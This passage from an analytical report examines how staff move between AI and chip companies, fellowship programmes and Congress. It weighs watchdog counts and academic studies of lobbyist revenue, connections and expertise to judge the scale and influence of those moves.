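Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest, saying the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress." His description fits the former OpenAI employee better than the programme, since Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker and Horizon says it takes no corporate money. But his objection also applies to a charity with strong views on AI, because it too may care about the outcome of a bill.

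Zwetsloot answered these criticisms in the Chronicle interview that November. He said Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", Horizon does not teach fellows policy positions, and fellows and their hosts set the agenda. Asked whether hiring from big AI companies gave those companies undue influence, he replied that some former employees are quite critical of them. Zwetsloot had spent a few months at OpenAI as a contractor.

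The Washington Examiner returned to the subject after August 2025, this time over export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. It also focused on Horizon's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear an AI catastrophe. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China.

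Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The newspaper's report therefore shows that the fellow had an opportunity to influence the bill, but not whether they did. Many national security conservatives also want export controls, so Banks had his own reasons to write such a bill. The newspaper found firmer evidence about a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whom Horizon itself described in a profile as having worked on "supporting export controls".

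Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that the host organisation decides what fellows work on. A person close to the institute said fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

The worry in the 2023 investigation was that Horizon fellows would protect AI companies from regulation, while the bill at issue in the 2025 investigation would have restricted a chip maker's sales. Both accounts could be true of different fellows, but together they make it hard to treat Horizon as an arm of the AI industry.

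### From AI and chip companies to Congress

Few people from AI labs or chip companies appear by name in records of congressional jobs, and nearly all of those who do came in as fellows. The clearest case is Max Katz, who was a senior solutions architect at Nvidia before he joined Heinrich's office in 2022 through Open Philanthropy's first fellowship. He worked on technology and energy and supported the Senate AI Caucus. The announcement does not give the date he left the office, so it is unclear whether he was still there for the forums in 2023.

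The former OpenAI employee in Blumenthal's office is the only documented move from a leading AI lab, and Lazzaro does not name the person.

Five of TechCongress's sixteen January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows had worked for a large technology or chip company. Indri Adisoemarta, who built semiconductor manufacturing models at Intel, went to Representative Doris Matsui's office to work on energy, environment and technology policy. Yalini Prabhakaran had recently led responsible AI work at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and joined the Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee to cover AI and antitrust. The others had worked at Google, Meta and LinkedIn. None of the sixteen biographies mentions OpenAI or Anthropic.

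Most of these people had technical jobs and did not try to influence government for their employers, so their moves fall outside a strict definition of the revolving door. That definition would cover a company lobbyist who became an aide. These people could still bring a former employer's outlook with them or hope to go back, but readers cannot tell either from a biography.

Several records could identify more cases:

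- **Senate fellow registrations.** A Senate office must register each fellow with the Ethics Committee within 30 days and update the form every quarter. These forms would identify the fellows but not ordinary staff.
- **Payroll records.** Both chambers publish the names and pay of their employees. The records do not give previous employers, so a researcher would have to check each name against a biography or an online profile.
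- **Financial disclosures.** Senior aides and some fellows must file these, and they can reveal recent income from an AI company or shares in one.

Even these would miss some of the help people get in making such moves. Horizon's Career Accelerator, which began in 2025, offers grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to work in AI policy. A lab engineer who used one to prepare for an ordinary congressional job would appear on the payroll like any other aide.

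## What watchdog counts and academic studies show about scale and influence

In 2025, 866 members of Congress and congressional aides left for lobbying or related private-sector jobs, according to LegiStorm. That was 60 percent more than in 2024 and the most on record, ahead of 777 in 2007. The total covers every policy subject, and LegiStorm does not say how many went to work on AI.

### Moves between Congress and lobbying

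Part of the 2025 rise reflects the election calendar, since fewer people change jobs in a presidential election year and the numbers usually recover the year after. The 2007 peak had a different cause. Shepherd and You (2019), in *Exit Strategy*, suggest that many aides left early that year to avoid the tighter cooling-off rules Congress was about to pass.

Far fewer people moved from lobbying to jobs in Congress. LegiStorm counted 125 in 2025, up from 77 in 2024. Ninety-one of the 125 were Republicans, whose party had just taken control of both chambers.

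*Swamp report* (Hetrick, 2020) describes an earlier LegiStorm count of 10,325 current and former aides and 520 former members who had worked as lobbyists or foreign agents over twenty years. The figure for aides excluded anyone Congress had not paid, such as fellows and unpaid interns, and anyone who lobbied only state governments. It also excluded thousands of former aides in government-relations jobs who did not think the law required them to register. If LegiStorm used the same rules in 2025, its count omits Horizon fellows and the unregistered policy staff of AI companies. Former members probably make up only a small part of the 866.

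LegiStorm's post on 2025 lists 113 "recent staff" for Senator Schumer, the most for any member, in a section on the offices that produced the most lobbyists that year. The number is almost certainly a running total. Shepherd and You found that the average senator's personal office had 52 staff, so losing 113 aides in one year would be extraordinary. In an earlier LegiStorm post, *Top “revolving door” offices lean Democratic*, Mynatt (2024) reported that 102 former Schumer staff had become lobbyists. LegiStorm does not define "recent", so the 113 may include people who left long before the AI Insight Forums.

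### People who lobby on AI

*Generative Influence*, a Public Citizen report (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI issues at least once in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. In 2022 the figure was 1,332, or 11 percent.

Tanglis and O'Grady searched House lobbying filings for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as facial recognition. Nine in ten of the lobbyists they counted for 2025 had filings that mentioned AI itself. They acknowledge that a keyword search misses filings with vaguer wording, such as "energy infrastructure" for a data centre. It can also count people who have little to do with AI, such as a lobbyist who works mainly on taxes but whose filing mentions AI once.

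The list of the biggest employers of AI lobbyists shows how broad the category is. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, and the tax software company Intuit had 51. Walmart and Nvidia each had 28. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 31 organisations on the list.

Much of the growth probably came from established lobbyists who added AI to their work. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, but the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036. Tanglis and O'Grady did not record anyone's past jobs, so their count does not separate former aides from people who never worked in government.

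### Former Biden officials at AI companies

AI companies have also hired from the executive branch. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. The group ran targeted searches, judged seniority from job titles and duties, and checked work histories against professional biographies and government records. Its definition of the industry includes chip makers, defense firms, consultancies with AI clients, and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups.

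OpenAI had hired 22 of these officials, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). The figure for Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, is less certain because the heading gives three people and the text gives two.

Some of these officials sell to the government or partner with it, which is different from lobbying. Joel Meyer, who held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, heads Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Defense Department official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. The newsletter includes no dates for either person's jobs.

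The Revolving Door Project chose to track Biden officials because they might return to power under a future Democratic president, so its tracker cannot show whether AI companies prefer Democrats to Republicans. It also does not compare these hires with the number of senior Biden officials who went to other industries, so it is hard to tell whether 100 hires is a lot.

### Why nobody can add these numbers together

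| Count | Who is in it | Only former congressional aides? | Only AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegiStorm | 866 people who moved from Congress to lobbying in 2025 | No, includes former members | No |
| Tanglis and O'Grady | 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025 | No, includes people with no government experience | AI may be one issue among many |
| Revolving Door Project | Over 100 former senior Biden officials | No, covers the executive branch | Yes, but includes jobs outside policy |

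Adding the totals would count some people more than once and leave others out. Benjamin Merkel, who went from Senator Murray's office to the White House and later to Anthropic, could fit all three definitions in a 2026 count. A former aide who joined a think tank's AI programme without registering as a lobbyist would fit none of them.

Older research allows only a rough estimate of how many of Public Citizen's 3,570 AI lobbyists are former aides. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that 11 percent of the lobbyists who could be matched to a professional directory had been aides. The *Data Appendix* to *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) puts the share at about 14 percent for in-house lobbyists. Those shares would mean between 390 and 490 former aides.

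That range is only a rough guide to scale. Both shares come from data that end in 2008. The range would also include someone who left Congress in 1995 and now mentions AI in a filing for a hospital association, so it does not estimate how many aides who handled AI moved to AI companies.

Fang's *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists* says that AI firms have hired "hundreds" of former government officials. The article gives no method for that figure, and the nine people it names are all former members of Congress.

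Existing records would allow a better count. OpenSecrets, a group that compiles lobbying data, describes lobbyists' past government jobs. Shepherd and You combined these descriptions with congressional payroll data and identified 4,520 aides who had become lobbyists. A researcher could do the same for filings that mention AI, then check each person's employer and dates.

### What clients pay for

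Most academic research on former aides uses lobbyists' revenue, because it appears in filings. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator changed when that senator left office. These lobbyists still knew as much about policy and procedure as before, but no longer had a former boss in the Senate. Their revenue fell by 24 percent at once and stayed down, and the loss was larger when the senator was more senior.

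The sample was 1,113 former aides who had become lobbyists, with data for every six months from 1998 to 2008. The 24 percent figure matches a coefficient of 0.24 on the logarithm of revenue, which strictly converts to a fall of about 21 percent. The estimate for former House aides was less than half as large and disappeared under an alternative measure of revenue. The two most likely direct moves to Anthropic were from House offices, so the Senate result may not apply to them.

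When a senator joined the Finance Committee or a representative joined Ways and Means, the two committees that write tax law, their former aides' revenue rose by roughly half. Joining Appropriations made no clear difference to their revenue.

These results are strong evidence that clients pay for a connection to a particular politician, but they do not fully separate access from expertise. A former aide knows what one senator cares about and which arguments work, and that knowledge also loses most of its value when the senator leaves.

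Connections to other aides also appear to be valuable. In *Cashing In On Connections*, McCrain counted each lobbyist's former colleagues from congressional offices who still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year of lobbying. McCrain predicted that lobbyists with 128 such contacts would bring in $155,000 more a year than those with 70. For lobbyists with certain backgrounds, the difference was $360,000.

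McCrain compared different lobbyists with each other, so part of the gap could reflect ability that job titles do not capture. The published version, *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), still concludes that these lobbyists are worth more mainly because of their ties to former coworkers. If so, a former House personal aide can use much of this value immediately, despite the cooling-off period.

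Bertrand and colleagues compared connections with expertise, using records on about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign, and as a specialist if at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work in every active year was on the same issue.

Connections raised the price of lobbying more than expertise did. A report by outside lobbyists was worth 8 to 10 percent more if someone on the team had a relevant connection, and 3 to 5 percent more if the team had a relevant specialist. A connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300 to an average report of $63,200.

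Bertrand and colleagues found no extra premium for past work as an aide once they accounted for connections and expertise, but teams made up entirely of people with White House experience charged over 20 percent more than teams with none. Aides may still have benefited from their old jobs if they made their connections there. Donations are also an imperfect stand-in for relationships, since they picked up only about 40 percent of the pairs in which the lobbyist had once worked for the politician.

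Lobbyists' choice of issues also suggests that they sell connections. When politicians changed committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to take up the new committee's issues, but only if the lobbyist and the politician belonged to the same party. Lobbyists who follow a politician to a new subject, say from health care to defense, are probably not selling deep knowledge of either.

But politicians also seem to want expertise. Among the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, about 26 percent of the specialists came from the opposing party, compared with about 17 percent of the nonspecialists. Bertrand and colleagues argue that one would expect this if politicians talk to specialists to learn, because hearing from people with opposite biases makes it easier to work out the truth.

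The researchers also found that when an issue suddenly became prominent in Congress, specialists did not earn more. Instead, nonspecialists began to lobby on it. Public Citizen's figures suggest something similar has happened with AI.

The revenue studies all cover outside lobbyists, whose clients pay for specific work. An in-house lobbyist at an AI lab earns a salary that does not appear in any filing. Labs may value the same things as those clients when they hire, but the studies did not test that.

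### How aides behave before they leave

The prospect of a lobbying job could also affect aides while they still work in Congress. Shepherd and You examined this with payroll data on personal and committee staff from 2001 to 2014. They compared how much members achieved when employing more or fewer aides who later became lobbyists.

Shepherd and You found that House members with more future lobbyists on staff sponsored more bills and got more of their proposals through Congress. This held even when they compared the same member at different times. They found no such effect in the Senate, where almost every member had employed a future lobbyist, leaving less variation to study.

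Shepherd and You think aides work harder to show potential employers what they can do. To test this, they looked at aides whose bosses left suddenly, for example after an election defeat or a death. Those aides could not have planned their exit, and their offices showed no rise in productivity before the aides left. Other offices did show one, although the difference between aides' last terms and their earlier terms was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

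Members with future lobbyists on staff sponsored more bills on health, the environment and domestic commerce. Lobbying clients care especially about health and commerce, so the additional bills do not necessarily benefit the public. Tanglis and O'Grady calculate that AI would now rank fourth among lobbying issues, behind the federal budget, taxes and health. Ambitious aides therefore have a clear career reason to work on AI bills, but Shepherd and You's data end too early to show whether aides have acted on that incentive.

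Congressional aides who later become lobbyists also appear to give lobbying firms more access. Shepherd and You used disclosures from 2007 to 2010 under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who represent foreign interests. Offices with more future lobbyists had more contact with the firms that might later hire them, mostly through the aides rather than the member. The pattern was clearest for aides who joined lobbying firms and weaker for those who became in-house lobbyists, the route most relevant to AI labs.

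### Access or expertise

The Revolving Door Project argues that AI companies hire former officials to secure lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The usual reply is that Congress and the companies both need scarce expertise. Shepherd and You note that Congress has fewer aides than in the early 1990s and that their pay has stagnated or fallen after inflation. McCrain argues that lobbyists are filling the gap. Companies need people who understand how a bill moves through Congress.

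The revenue studies support the access argument, since clients pay more for connections than for subject knowledge. The finding that politicians listen to specialists from the other party supports the reply that expertise matters. Shepherd and You's results partly support both arguments. Staffers who later become lobbyists seem to make House offices more productive, but they also give more time to potential employers.

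The reply is weaker for AI than it first appears, because Congress most lacks technical knowledge, and a former aide's main expertise is usually in how Congress works. The engineers and researchers who arrive through fellowships are a better example of people bringing scarce expertise into government, though their funding has also raised questions about influence.

Expertise can also give a company an advantage without any improper contact. Benjamin Schwartz led the national security division of the Commerce Department's chip-funding office and later joined OpenAI, where his understanding of how such programmes work could be useful even if he never called a former colleague. The Revolving Door Project describes former officials' knowledge as invaluable to AI companies, so it objects to expertise as well as access.

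None of the general studies measures whether former aides changed AI policy. In *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the wider research, Bombardini and Trebbi list the effect of lobbying on governments' policy choices as one of the main unresolved problems.

Tanglis and O'Grady go further and claim that the surge in AI lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their evidence is that lobbying grew while Congress failed to pass meaningful rules. But many bills fail for reasons other than lobbying, and parts of the industry have also failed to get laws they wanted. OpenAI has pushed for federal law to override state AI rules, yet Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to pass such a measure failed in 2025, when the number of AI lobbyists was at a record high.
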